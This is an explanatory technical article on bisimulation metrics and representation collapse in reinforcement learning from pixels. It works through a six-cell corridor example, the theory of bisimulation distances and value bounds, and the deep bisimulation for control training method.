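# Bisimulation-style state abstractions for reinforcement learning from pixels, and how representations collapse

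## States, pixels and what it means for a representation to collapse

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent often sees the world through a camera, and much of what the camera records is irrelevant to its next action. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driving agent, which needs the positions and speeds of other vehicles and the state of the traffic lights but not the colour of the buildings. State representation learning is the attempt to select the relevant information automatically. A network called the encoder turns each observation, here usually a short stack of images, into a short vector called the representation, and the agent chooses its actions from that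 vector alone.

An encoder that gives several observations the same representation performs a state abstraction. One family of methods groups states by bisimulation, a relation between states that have equal rewards and equivalent futures. In these methods and their alternatives, training an encoder to ignore irrelevant details such as clouds and buildings can also make it ignore differences that matter to the agent, a failure researchers call collapse. In the worst case, the encoder gives every observation the same representation.

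### Decision processes and a corridor

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At every time step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a), and the world moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and then follows its policy.

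The running example is a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, with a wall at each end. The agent can go left or right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. Each step spent in cell 5 earns a reward of 1, every other step earns 0, and the discount is 0.9. The best policy is to always go right, which keeps the agent in cell 5 once it gets there. Cell 5 is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and each other cell is worth 0.9 times its right-hand neighbour: 9 for cell 4, 8.1 for cell 3, and so on down to 5.90 for cell 0.

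The corridor has the Markov property. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define this to mean that the current state and action predict the next state and the reward just as well as the full history does. An agent that goes right from cell 3 will be in cell 4, however it got to cell 3. Almost all reinforcement learning algorithms assume this property, but single images often lack it. A still picture of a swinging pole, for example, shows its angle but not its speed. The common remedy is to stack the last few frames, and Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, treat the stack as the full state.

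Most agents in this field have two networks on top of the encoder, an actor that outputs the policy and a critic that estimates Q. A typical encoder has four convolutional layers and outputs 50 numbers, which both networks read. In *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), only the critic's errors change the encoder. The agent stores the observation, action, reward and next observation from each step in a replay buffer, and trains on random batches from it. So the encoder, the policy and the data all change together. In the corridor, every reward in the buffer is zero until the agent finds cell 5, and the encoder is already learning from those zeros.

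### Images that reveal a hidden state

An agent that is given cell numbers in the six-cell corridor needs no encoder. The difficulty starts when it sees pictures of the corridor instead. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019) set out a model for this case, the block Markov decision process, in which a small number of hidden states generate a very large number of possible observations. The model assumes that two different hidden states never produce the same image. A perfect decoder from images to states therefore exists, although the agent does not know what it is.

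A block process has no notion of relevance, however. If a video plays behind the corridor, the hidden state includes the video frame as well as the cell. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, therefore split the hidden state into a pair (s, ξ). The task part s responds to the agent's actions. The exogenous noise ξ evolves by itself:

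P(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(ξ′ | ξ)

and the reward ignores ξ. Their illustration is an agent walking through a park past a pond, where s is its position on the path and ξ covers the ducks, the ripples and the light. Ducks are harder to ignore than a grainy lens, because their movements have a pattern over time that a network can learn. Both conditions on ξ matter. A traffic light also changes by itself, but it affects the reward, so it is not exogenous noise in this sense.

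Suppose the corridor's background is a looping video of 100 frames. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, model video this way, with ξ as the frame number, which goes up by one at each step until the loop restarts. There are now 600 possible images and 600 hidden states, but the task distinguishes only the six cells. The ideal encoder, which Luo and colleagues call the oracle encoder, outputs the cell and ignores the frame. An agent with that encoder learns what to do in cell 3 once, whereas an agent whose representation also contains the frame may have to learn it a hundred times, and again when the video changes. For exploration, Efroni and colleagues proved that if the task part of the state moves almost deterministically, an agent can learn to reach every task state from a number of samples that grows with the number of task states and does not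 depend on the number of backgrounds.

### Four kinds of failure

Efroni and colleagues use "under-abstraction" for an encoder that keeps a separate copy of each cell for each background. This is wasteful but loses no information. Collapse is the opposite problem, where the encoder merges states that it should keep distinct.

In total collapse, every observation gets the same representation. All 600 corridor images become one vector, so the critic can output only one number when it should output values from 5.90 to 10. A policy can still act optimally in this corridor, because going right is best in every cell. If the reward were in cell 2 instead, the agent would have to go right from cell 0 and left from cell 5, which no policy can do on a constant input.

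False merging is the local version of collapse, in which states that require different actions get the same representation. With the reward in cell 2, cells 1 and 3 require opposite actions. But both are one step from the reward and have the same value, so an encoder that kept only the information needed to compute the value function V could merge them without any error in V.

Merging cells can do harm even when they share the same best action. Suppose the reward is back in cell 5 and cells 3 and 4 are merged. An agent wandering at random is in each equally often, so a step right from the merged state appears to reach cell 5 half the time. But if the agent has just moved left out of cell 5, it must be in cell 4, and a step right is certain to take it back. Because history improves the prediction, the merged representation is no longer Markov. Allen and colleagues work through a four-state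 example with the same two probabilities, a half without the history and 1 with it, in which the agent may have to remember arbitrarily far back to know where it is. In a Markov abstraction, the current representation and action predict what follows as well as the whole history does.

In dimensional collapse, which is harder to see, the representations differ from one another, but only along a few of the available directions. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained an image encoder with 128 outputs and computed their covariance matrix over a validation set. The singular values of that matrix measure how much the vectors spread in each independent direction. Some had dropped to zero, even though the training loss explicitly pushed the representations of different images apart.

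Looking at each output separately does not reveal the problem. If a corridor encoder has two outputs, both equal to the cell number, each has a variance of about 2.9, which looks healthy. But the covariance matrix has singular values of about 5.8 and 0, because the second output repeats the first. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) criticizes an earlier measure of collapse for looking at one dimension at a time. Whether the lost directions matter depends on the task. This encoder is still usable because a single direction is enough to keep the corridor's six cells apart, but a representation of a running robot with nine joints would lose a great deal of information if it varied along only one direction.

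Embedding explosion is the opposite failure, in which representations grow without bound during training. Rewards in the corridor lie between 0 and 1, so no two states can differ in value by more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Distances built from rewards should also stay within 10, but in an explosion they keep growing past it. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, observed this with the method of Zhang and colleagues on a pole-balancing task, after narrowing the range of angles that earned a reward to one per cent of the usual range. The agent never learned the task.

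### Why the training loss gives no warning

An encoder drops the background or loses the agent's cell in the same way, by mapping two different images to the same vector. Pixel differences alone don't show which information to keep. A new video frame in the background changes most of the image, while a step from cell 3 to cell 4 moves one small figure. An encoder that favored larger visual changes would keep the video and drop the agent.

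The training loss may not fix this. The self-prediction loss, for example, measures how well a second network predicts the next representation from the current one and the action. The table gives the lowest error that any predictor could reach on the corridor with each of four encoders, when the agent moves at random.

| What the encoder outputs | Different vectors for 600 images | Lowest self-prediction error | Cells kept apart? | Background dropped? |
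|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cell | 6 | 0 | yes | yes |
| The cell and the video frame | 600 | 0 | yes | no |
| The cell, with 3 and 4 merged | 5 | above 0 | not all | yes |
| The same vector always | 1 | 0 | no | yes |

The ideal encoder gets a perfect score, but so does one that keeps the whole video, because a looping video is easy to predict. An encoder that outputs a constant also gets a perfect score. Allen and colleagues point out that this is possible because the encoder produces both the input and the target of the prediction, so it can make the task trivial by mapping everything to zero. The loss increases when the encoder makes the small mistake of merging cells 3 and 4, but not when it makes the large mistake of merging all the cells.

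Losses that use reward are no better at preventing collapse while rewards are missing. Efroni and colleagues note that bisimulation merges all states into one when the reward is the same everywhere. If an agent has never reached cell 5, a constant encoder fits every reward in the buffer. The loss can therefore fall whether the encoder has learned the corridor or collapsed, so distinguishing the two requires another measurement, such as the spread of the representations or the reward the agent goes on to earn.

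### The usual test bed

Most of the experiments use simulated robots from the *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018). Its tasks include swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning a body with a robot finger, and making a two-legged "cheetah" run. Rewards in the benchmark tasks lie between 0 and 1 per step and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so scores run from 0 to 1,000. Some rewards are smooth, such as the cheetah's, which rises in proportion to its speed up to 10 metres per second. Others are sparse, like the corridor's and that of the ball-in-cup task, where the agent gets 1 while the ball is in the cup and 0 otherwise. By default the agent receives positions and velocities, but a software wrapper can supply images instead.

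The plain suite cannot test filtering because, as Stone and colleagues observe, its camera, lighting and background never vary, so every change in the image reflects a change in a state variable that matters. *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already put real footage of driving cars behind Atari games and simulated robots. Zhang and colleagues used such footage in the Control Suite, comparing three settings: the plain background, drifting coloured circles, and natural video. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) still uses the same three. Stone and colleagues' Distracting Control Suite adds colour changes and moving cameras to the videos. These environments fit the split into s and ξ well. *DMC-VB* (2024) assigns joint positions, velocities and the goal to the task part, and background, camera viewpoint and the robot's colour to the noise.

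Distractors, meaning parts of the observation that affect neither the reward nor the task's dynamics, can greatly reduce an agent's score. Stone and colleagues trained agents on plain backgrounds and then blended in video. The best agents lost half their score before the video made up a tenth of the background. One of those agents, which used the standard soft actor-critic algorithm with randomly cropped training images, averaged 836 over six tasks without distractors. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) reports 270 for the same method on the same tasks with distractors, tested on videos new to the agent.

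Papers use "natural video" to mean different things. *Combining Reconstruction and Contrastive Methods for Multimodal Representations in RL* (2023) compares the set-ups. Some studies draw a random colour clip for each episode and keep separate clips for evaluation. Others convert the footage to grey and play the same video behind every training episode. The grey version is common in work on bisimulation, and it may be too easy. Luo and colleagues trained and tested agents on 14 image-based tasks and found that, for soft actor-critic and other agents, grey video was not much harder than a plain background. Random noise in each background pixel, redrawn at every step, was harder than any of the videos. A high score with grey video is therefore weak evidence that an encoder has learned to filter out the background.

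Neither the pixels nor a low loss can determine what a representation should keep, so each approach needs another signal. There are three main proposals. Zhang and colleagues train the encoder so that the distance between two representations matches a bisimulation distance, which compares the two states' rewards and the futures they lead to. Self-prediction methods train the encoder so that the current representation and action predict the next representation, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still lists collapse as a key challenge for these methods. Allen and colleagues use no reward and keep the information that two other networks need. One is an inverse model, which predicts the action that led from one observation to the next, and the other is a contrastive model, which distinguishes consecutive observations from unrelated ones.

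## Bisimulation: treating states as equal when rewards and futures match

Bisimulation comes from concurrency theory, the study of systems in which many processes run side by side. Robin Milner and David Park developed it around 1980 to define when two processes behave alike. Each must be able to match every step the other takes, and they must still behave alike afterwards. Larsen and Skou extended it to processes with random steps in 1991, and in 2003 Givan, Dean and Greig added rewards and applied it to Markov decision processes.

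The definition starts from a way of sorting states into blocks. The sorting is a bisimulation relation if any two states s and t in the same block satisfy two conditions for every action a:

R(s, a) = R(t, a)

P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) for every block C

Here P(C | s, a) is the total probability of landing in block C. Several sortings can meet these conditions. Giving every state its own block always meets them, but it is useless because it groups no states together. Two states are bisimilar if at least one valid sorting puts them in the same block, so the sorting of interest is the coarsest valid one.

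Givan, Dean and Greig showed how to find it by repeated splitting. In the corridor example, all 600 images start in one block. Rewards separate the 100 images of cell 5 from the rest. A step right from cell 4 now lands in the new block with probability 1, while a step right from any lower cell never does, so cell 4 splits off. Cells 3, 2 and 1 follow in turn, which leaves cell 0 by itself. After that nothing splits, because two images of the same cell earn the same reward and lead to the same neighbouring cell whatever the video is showing. The result is six blocks of 100 images, the same grouping the oracle encoder would produce. The procedure doesn't need anyone to label the video as irrelevant, but it does need the true rewards and transition probabilities for every image.

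Li, Walsh and Littman compared bisimulation with other abstractions in 2006 and placed it among the finer ones, which merge fewer states. A coarser rule merges states whenever their actions have equal optimal values. Bisimilar states always meet this condition, but so do some states that are not bisimilar. Suppose one state gives a reward of 0.9 immediately and nothing later, while another gives nothing immediately and a reward of 1 one step later. With a discount of 0.9, both are worth 0.9, so the coarser rule can merge them. Bisimulation keeps them apart because their immediate rewards differ. Bisimulation keeps more states, but the resulting abstraction is Markov. Its blocks form a smaller decision process with correct rewards and transition probabilities, and an agent can plan in it directly.

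### From a relation to a distance

A tiny change in a reward or transition probability can stop two states from being exactly bisimilar. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) illustrates this with four states and a single action. Only state v can give a reward, and states s and t each have some chance of moving to v. If v's reward is exactly zero, all four states are bisimilar. If it is positive, however small, s and t are bisimilar only when they have the same probability of reaching v. Probabilities of 0.100 and 0.101 put them in different blocks, although the values of the two states barely differ. An agent that estimates these probabilities from data will almost never get two equal estimates, so it will merge almost no states.

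Ferns and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance that is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar. (It is a pseudometric rather than a metric because two different states can be at distance zero.) That condition alone is too weak, since a distance of 1 between every pair of non-bisimilar states would satisfy it and be as brittle as the yes-or-no relation. They therefore also required the distance to change smoothly as rewards and transition probabilities change.

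Comparing rewards is easy, since their difference will do. Comparing two probability distributions over next states is harder, and for this the metric uses the Wasserstein distance, also known as the Kantorovich distance. Think of the first distribution, P, as piles of earth and the second, Q, as holes of the same total size. A transport plan λ(x, y) states how much earth goes from x to y, and moving one unit costs d(x, y). The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

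W(d)(P, Q) = min over λ of Σ λ(x, y) · d(x, y)

where the amounts leaving each x add up to P(x) and the amounts arriving at each y add up to Q(y). Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, and a step right from cell 3 succeeds with probability 0.9 in one version and 0.8 in another. The two distributions differ by a probability of 0.1, which the cheapest plan moves between cells 3 and 4. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 · d(3, 4), which is small if the two cells are similar. A simpler measure, total variation, would give 0.1 whichever two cells were involved. When every move is certain, as in the original corridor, each distribution is a single pile and the Wasserstein distance is just the distance between the two next states.

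The bisimulation metric combines the two comparisons:

d(s, t) = max over a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · W(d)(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ]

Two states are far apart if some action gives different rewards in them or leads from them to states that are far apart. Ferns and colleagues multiply the reward term by a constant so that no distance exceeds 1. The version above does not scale the reward term, which keeps distances in the same units as values.

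Although d appears on both sides, the equation has exactly one solution. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong point to the standard argument, which is that the right-hand side is a contraction. Suppose two guesses at the distance differ by at most δ on any pair of states. A transport plan moves a total probability of 1, so the average distance it moves probability differs by at most δ between the two guesses, and so does the smallest average over all plans. The discount shrinks this difference to at most γδ, and taking the maximum over actions cannot enlarge it. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly therefore brings any two guesses closer together, and by the Banach fixed-point theorem they converge to a single solution. In the corridor, starting from a guess of zero everywhere, 66 rounds bring every distance within 0.01 of its true value.

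The argument needs a discount factor γ below 1. If two states earn no reward and never change, the distance d between them must satisfy d = γd. This forces d to be zero when γ is 0.9 but allows any number when γ is 1. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, avoid this problem by defining the distance as the value of a two-player game. This value is unique even without a discount, although it can be infinite.

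Computing the metric exactly is slow because each round solves a transport problem for every pair of states and every action. The total work grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of states. For 600 images, that factor alone is about 130 billion. *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2012) reduced the computation with network optimisation and sampling. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) extended the theory to continuous states, such as those of simulated robots.

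### The distance for one policy

The maximum over actions brings in behaviour that the agent may never show. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, proposed comparing states only under the agent's own policy π. Let R^π(s) be the average reward in s when the policy chooses the action, and P^π(· | s) the resulting distribution over next states. The on-policy bisimulation metric is the solution of

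d^π(s, t) = |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ · W(d^π)(P^π(· | s), P^π(· | t))

For the policy "always go right" in the corridor, the distances can be worked out by hand:

- **Cells 4 and 5.** The rewards differ by 1, and one step later both agents are in cell 5. The distance is 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 1.
- **Cells 3 and 4.** Neither earns anything now, and one step later the agents are in cells 4 and 5. The distance is 0.9 · 1 = 0.9.
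- **Cells 0 and 3.** The agent from cell 3 reaches cell 5 after two steps and the agent from cell 0 after five. Their rewards differ at steps 2, 3 and 4, so the distance is 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 = 2.1951.
- **Two pictures of one cell.** The rewards agree at every step, so the distance is 0 whatever the two video frames are.

The third calculation suggests that the metric can also be read as the total discounted difference in reward between two runs of the same policy, one from each state. If the runs are random, the metric uses the pairing of runs with the smallest total, among pairings that don't use knowledge of either run's future. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (Calo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to compute the metric for finite processes from sampled transitions, without knowing the transition probabilities.

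### What a small distance guarantees

In the corridor, the distance between cells 0 and 3 equals the gap in their values, 8.1 − 5.9049 = 2.1951. In general the distance is at least as large as the gap:

|V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ d^π(s, t)

The proof builds up both sides one step at a time. Let V₀ and d₀ be zero everywhere, and let Vₙ and dₙ be the results of applying the equations for the value and the distance n times. The bound holds at n = 0. Suppose it holds at n, and let λ be the cheapest transport plan between the next states of s and those of t, with costs dₙ. The amounts in the plan add up to the two distributions, so

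Vₙ₊₁(s) − Vₙ₊₁(t) = R^π(s) − R^π(t) + γ Σ λ(x, y) · [Vₙ(x) − Vₙ(y)]

By assumption each bracket is at most dₙ(x, y), so the sum is at most the average of dₙ under the plan, which is the Wasserstein distance. The right-hand side is then at most |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γW(dₙ), which is dₙ₊₁(s, t). Swapping s and t gives the same bound on the negative difference. As n grows, both sides converge, so the bound also holds for V^π and d^π. Castro proved this result for the on-policy metric. Ferns and colleagues had already proved the corresponding result for the full metric and the optimal value function V*. The only extra step there is that two maxima over actions differ by at most the largest difference for any single action.

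In the corridor, the distance equals the value gap exactly because the cell further right never earns less reward than the other at any step. If each state earns more than the other at different steps, the reward differences cancel in the value gap but add up in the distance. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, suppose one state gives a reward of 0.9 now and another gives a reward of 1 a step later. Their value gap is zero, but their distance is 0.9 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.8. A small distance therefore guarantees similar values, but states can have the same value and still be far apart.

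The bound also applies when an agent merges states that are close but not bisimilar. Suppose no block contains two states more than 2ε apart, and each block takes the average rewards and transition probabilities of its members. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong proved that the value of a state under π then differs from the value of its block by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). This worst-case bound can be very loose. If the agent merges cells 3 and 4, which are 0.9 apart, the bound allows an error of 0.9/0.1 = 9, even though values only go up to 10. Under "always go right", the merged cell's value is 8.18, while the true values are 8.1 and 9, so the largest error is 0.82.

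Ferns and colleagues found the same pattern for the full metric on a five-by-five grid. Their bound rose and fell with the true error as they merged more states, but it became looser as the discount approached 1. They also tried a metric based on total variation, which was between 100 and 10,000 times faster to compute. At high discounts, it jumped from merging no states to merging all of them.

Both bounds assume that the metric's weight on future differences, c, is at least as large as the agent's discount, γ. If c is smaller, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's bound on the value gap gains an extra term, 2(γ − c)/((1 − γ)(1 − c)). With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.5, this term is 16, which is larger than any possible gap in the corridor, so the bound guarantees nothing. They nevertheless got surprisingly strong results in experiments with a smaller weight.

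### Too cautious or too willing to merge

Zurek and colleagues' game shows why the full metric can far exceed the difference in value between two states. Two players start from a pair of states. The challenger picks an action, which both states must take, and collects the difference in reward. The matcher chooses how to pair up the next states, and play continues from there. The distance is what the challenger collects when both play well. From cells 4 and 5, the challenger collects 1 and chooses a step left, which moves the pair to cells 3 and 4. A step right brings it back to 4 and 5, and the challenger collects again. Repeating this forever, which no sensible agent in the corridor would do, yields 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.26, over five times the value gap.

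| Pair | Gap in optimal value | On-policy distance, "always go right" | Full distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells 4 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 5.26 |
| Cells 3 and 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.74 |
| Cells 0 and 3 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 4.99 |
| Two pictures of one cell | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full metric puts cells 3 and 4 almost as far apart as cells 0 and 3, although the gap in value between cells 0 and 3 is more than twice the gap between cells 3 and 4. Castro gives a more extreme example, in which two states have the same optimal value, 10K, where K can be arbitrarily large, but need different actions to get it. The full metric compares each action only with the same action in the other state, so the distance between the states is also 10K. An alternative called lax bisimulation can match an action in one state with a different action in the other, which reduces this distance to zero. Castro notes that it still counts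 actions that no good policy would take.

The on-policy metric avoids these comparisons but depends on the policy. Under "always go left", an agent that starts in any of cells 0 to 4 never receives a reward, so the distance between any two of these cells is zero. An encoder that matched these distances perfectly would merge all five cells, and a learner trying to improve on the policy could no longer tell that cell 4 is one step from the reward. The distances change once the agent starts going right, but by then the encoder may have discarded the information that distinguishes the cells.

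False merging can happen even under an optimal policy. In the earlier example, with the reward in cell 2, an optimal policy steps right from cell 1 and left from cell 3. Both moves earn nothing and end in cell 2, so the on-policy distance between cells 1 and 3 is zero. Under the full metric, the distance is at least 0.9, because stepping right from cell 1 leads to the reward, while stepping right from cell 3 leads away from it. The value bound holds in both cases, but it applies to the values of the policy that defined the metric, which is not enough for an agent that has to choose actions from the representation.

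### Does averaging the rewards cause the merging?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the averaging of rewards over actions. Their example has three states. In state 1, the policy picks one of two actions with equal probability: a₀ earns 0 and stays put, and a₁ earns 1 and leads to state 3. State 2 works the same way, except that a₂ takes the place of a₁. State 3 earns ½ at every step forever. Every state therefore earns ½ on average, and the on-policy distance between states 1 and 2 is zero even though the policy acts differently in them. (States 1 and 3 are also at distance zero, for the same reason.)

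Their remedy is to take the difference before averaging. They draw an action independently for each state, take the absolute difference between the two rewards, add the discounted distance between the next states, and average over all draws. With the stated rewards and a discount of γ = 0.9, the distance between states 1 and 2 is 4/((2 − γ)(4 − γ)) = 1.17. The paper gives half that figure because its calculation uses ½ where the example has a reward of 1.

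The distance of 1.17 between states 1 and 2 is not evidence that they differ, because state 1 is also at distance 1.17 from itself. Two independent draws in state 1 differ half the time, and the rewards then differ by 1, just as they do between states 1 and 2, so the equation for both distances is the same. State 1 is even closer to state 3, at 0.91, than to itself. The revised distance measures how random the rewards are and does not help tell states 1 and 2 apart.

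It also leaves the corridor problem unsolved. When the reward is in cell 2 and the policy always takes the same action in a given cell, there is nothing to average, and the revised distance between cells 1 and 3 is still zero. The paper's other change is more promising. Zhang, Wang and colleagues define a distance between state–action pairs and train a second network, which takes the representation and the action as input, to match it. "Cell 1, go right" and "cell 3, go right" lead to different places, so the distance between them is above zero, and the second network could not match it if the encoder merged the two cells.

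The experiments don't show that the new reward term caused the gain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues modified two existing bisimulation methods, MICo and SimSR, and added each to DrQ-v2, an image-based agent that relies on data augmentation. On nine Control Suite tasks with three training runs each, the original versions scored below plain DrQ-v2 on seven. The modified SimSR beat DrQ-v2 on all nine and the modified MICo on eight. On a hard reaching task, the modifications raised MICo's score from 307 to 963. But the modified versions also included the state–action network and a learned weight between present and future differences, and removing either usually lowered the scores in a test on three tasks. The agents trained on the suite's default images, so the results don't show whether the revised distance helps an agent ignore a distracting background.

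### When the metrics ignore exogenous noise

Luo and colleagues prove that the full metric assigns distance zero to any two observations with the same task state, whatever their exogenous noise. The proof is by induction. All distances start at zero, and we assume that pairs with the same task state are still at zero after n rounds. Two pictures of cell 3 with different video frames are one such pair. Their rewards agree for every action because reward does not depend on the noise. Their next task state has the same distribution because the noise does not affect it. A transport plan can therefore pair each possible next picture of a cell only with pictures of that same cell, and every such pair has distance zero by assumption. The distance stays at zero in round n + 1, and so in the limit. The argument works for any exogenous noise, including video with patterns that a network could learn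 to predict.

The same proof works for the on-policy metric if the policy chooses actions with the same probabilities in any two observations that share a task state. "Always go right" meets this condition, but a policy that goes right on even video frames and left on odd ones does not. It moves from cell 4 to cell 5 if the frame is even and to cell 3 if the frame is odd, so the distance between those two pictures of cell 4 is positive.

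Luo and colleagues point out that even an optimal policy can fail the condition. Suppose that in some state one action gives a reward of 0.9 now and another gives a reward of 1 a step later. With a discount of 0.9 the two are equally good, so an optimal policy may use the background to choose between them. Two pictures of that state with different backgrounds can then have different immediate rewards, so the on-policy metric treats the background as relevant. Luo and colleagues also show that a theorem in Li, Walsh and Littman's 2006 paper fails for policies that depend on the noise. The theorem states that an abstraction based on bisimulation preserves the action values of every policy.

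When the policy reads its input from the encoder, the condition becomes circular. If the encoder already drops the video, the policy cannot depend on it, so the on-policy metric does not train the encoder to restore it. If the encoder still carries the video, the policy can react to it, perhaps by accident early in training, and the metric then trains the encoder to keep it.

Distances that sample the two next states independently, such as MICo and the revised distance of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, have an even weaker guarantee. Luo and colleagues note that MICo generally gives a positive distance to two observations with the same task state unless both the policy and the transitions are deterministic. The full metric is the only one of these distances that ignores exogenous noise under every policy, but its maximum over actions is intractable when actions are continuous, as they are for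 the simulated robots. All five metric-learning methods that Luo and colleagues tested approximate the on-policy metric or a relative of MICo instead.

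## Learning bisimulation distances from pixels

Computing an exact bisimulation metric over every possible camera image is impractical. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues turned the on-policy metric into a training loss for an encoder, in a method called deep bisimulation for control (DBC). DBC estimates the distance between two observations from their rewards and predicted futures, then trains the encoder to make the distance between their representations match that estimate. Later methods keep this approach but change how they compare the rewards, the futures or the representations.

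### One training step of DBC

After each step in the environment, the agent updates its encoder as follows:

1. It draws a batch of stored transitions from the replay buffer. Shuffling a copy of the batch gives every transition i a random partner j.
2. The encoder turns the two observations into representations zᵢ and zⱼ.
3. The agent takes the reward gap, |rᵢ − rⱼ|.
4. A second network, the transition model, predicts the next representation from each representation and its stored action. Its output is a Gaussian distribution, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of the 50 numbers in the representation.
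5. The agent computes the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians, W₂ = √(‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖σᵢ − σⱼ‖²).
6. It discounts this distance and adds the reward gap, which gives the target |rᵢ − rⱼ| + γW₂.
7. It changes the encoder slightly to reduce the squared error (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − target)².

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences, and ‖·‖ without a subscript is Euclidean (straight-line) length. The 2-Wasserstein distance resembles the earth-moving distance in the exact metric, but it squares each transport distance before averaging and then takes the square root of the average. Zhang and colleagues chose it because it has this short formula for Gaussians, so the agent does not have to search for the optimal transport plan.

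The target also depends on the encoder, because the transition model takes the encoder's outputs as input. DBC therefore applies a stop-gradient to the target, treating it as a fixed number during the update. Otherwise, the encoder could reduce the error by moving the target towards the current distance.

Suppose a batch pairs a picture of cell 4 in the corridor with a picture of cell 5, and the agent went right in both. The rewards are 0 and 1, and both moves end in cell 5, so with an accurate transition model the target is 1. If the two representations are 0.5 apart, the update pushes them further apart. For a pair from cells 3 and 4, the rewards are equal, so the target is 0.9 times the predicted distance between cells 4 and 5. That is 0.45 at first and rises to 0.9 as the representations of cells 4 and 5 separate. The effect of the reward spreads left one cell at a time, as it does when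 the exact metric is computed iteratively.

The same mechanism should remove the background from the representation. Two pictures of cell 3 with different video frames have no reward gap. If the agent took the same action in both, the target is 0.9 times the distance between their predicted successors, which again show the same cell. Each round of updates multiplies the distance by 0.9, so 44 rounds reduce it to a hundredth. With a discount of 0.99, which is common in these experiments, the same reduction takes 459 rounds.

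The metric loss, a self-prediction loss and the critic loss all update the encoder. The self-prediction loss trains the transition model to predict the representation of the stored next observation. The critic loss comes from soft actor-critic, the algorithm that learns the policy. Zhang and colleagues updated the policy, the encoder and the transition model in turn because they found a single combined loss less stable.

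### Where DBC departs from the theory

Zhang and colleagues prove that the exact metric still converges when the policy keeps improving towards an optimal one. They also show that if an encoder's worst error in matching the metric on any pair of states is 𝓛, the value bound grows by 2𝓛/((1 − γ)(1 − c)), where c is the metric's weight on the future. Their metric multiplies the reward term by 1 − c, so distances never exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ and c both 0.99, a worst error of 0.01 then adds 200 to the bound, although no value can exceed 100. The theorem therefore guarantees very little for a network that is roughly right on most pairs.

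The training loss also departs from the metric in several ways. For example, DBC measures the distance between current representations as the sum of absolute differences, but the distance between predicted ones as Euclidean length. If two representations differ equally in all 50 numbers, the first measure is √50, or about 7, times the second. A future difference that should have a weight of 0.9 then has a weight of about 0.13. If the representations differ in only one number, the two measures agree, so no single rescaling can correct the mismatch.

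In *Learning Representations via a Robust Behavioral Metric for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Pan (2022) go further and argue that using the 2-Wasserstein distance removes the guarantee of a unique solution unless both the policy and the dynamics are deterministic. This claim is too strong, because if two estimates of a distance differ by at most δ on every pair of states, the 2-Wasserstein distances built from them also differ by at most δ, so the usual contraction argument still works. DBC loses the guarantee because its formula always uses Euclidean distance as the ground metric, whatever distance the encoder is learning.

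Luo and colleagues found a different mismatch in the released code, which replaces both the sum of absolute differences and the absolute reward gap with a Huber distance. This distance is half the square of any difference below 1 and grows linearly after that. A reward gap of 1 then counts as 0.5, and a gap of 0.1 counts as only 0.005, a hundredth as much. Shrinking small gaps this way matters in tasks whose rewards change smoothly.

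Errors in the transition model also directly affect the target. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong extend the value bounds to approximate dynamics and attribute part of DBC's trouble to training that leaves the transition model underconstrained.

The stored actions and rewards cause a further problem because the on-policy metric describes the current policy, while the replay buffer also contains steps taken under earlier policies. Suppose the agent now always goes right, but the buffer still holds a step left from cell 3. If the batch pairs that step with a step right from another picture of cell 3, the next cells are 2 and 4. These are 1.71 apart under the current policy, so the target is 0.9 · 1.71 = 1.54. The exact distance between two pictures of the same cell is zero, but the update pushes them apart because of an action the agent no longer takes.

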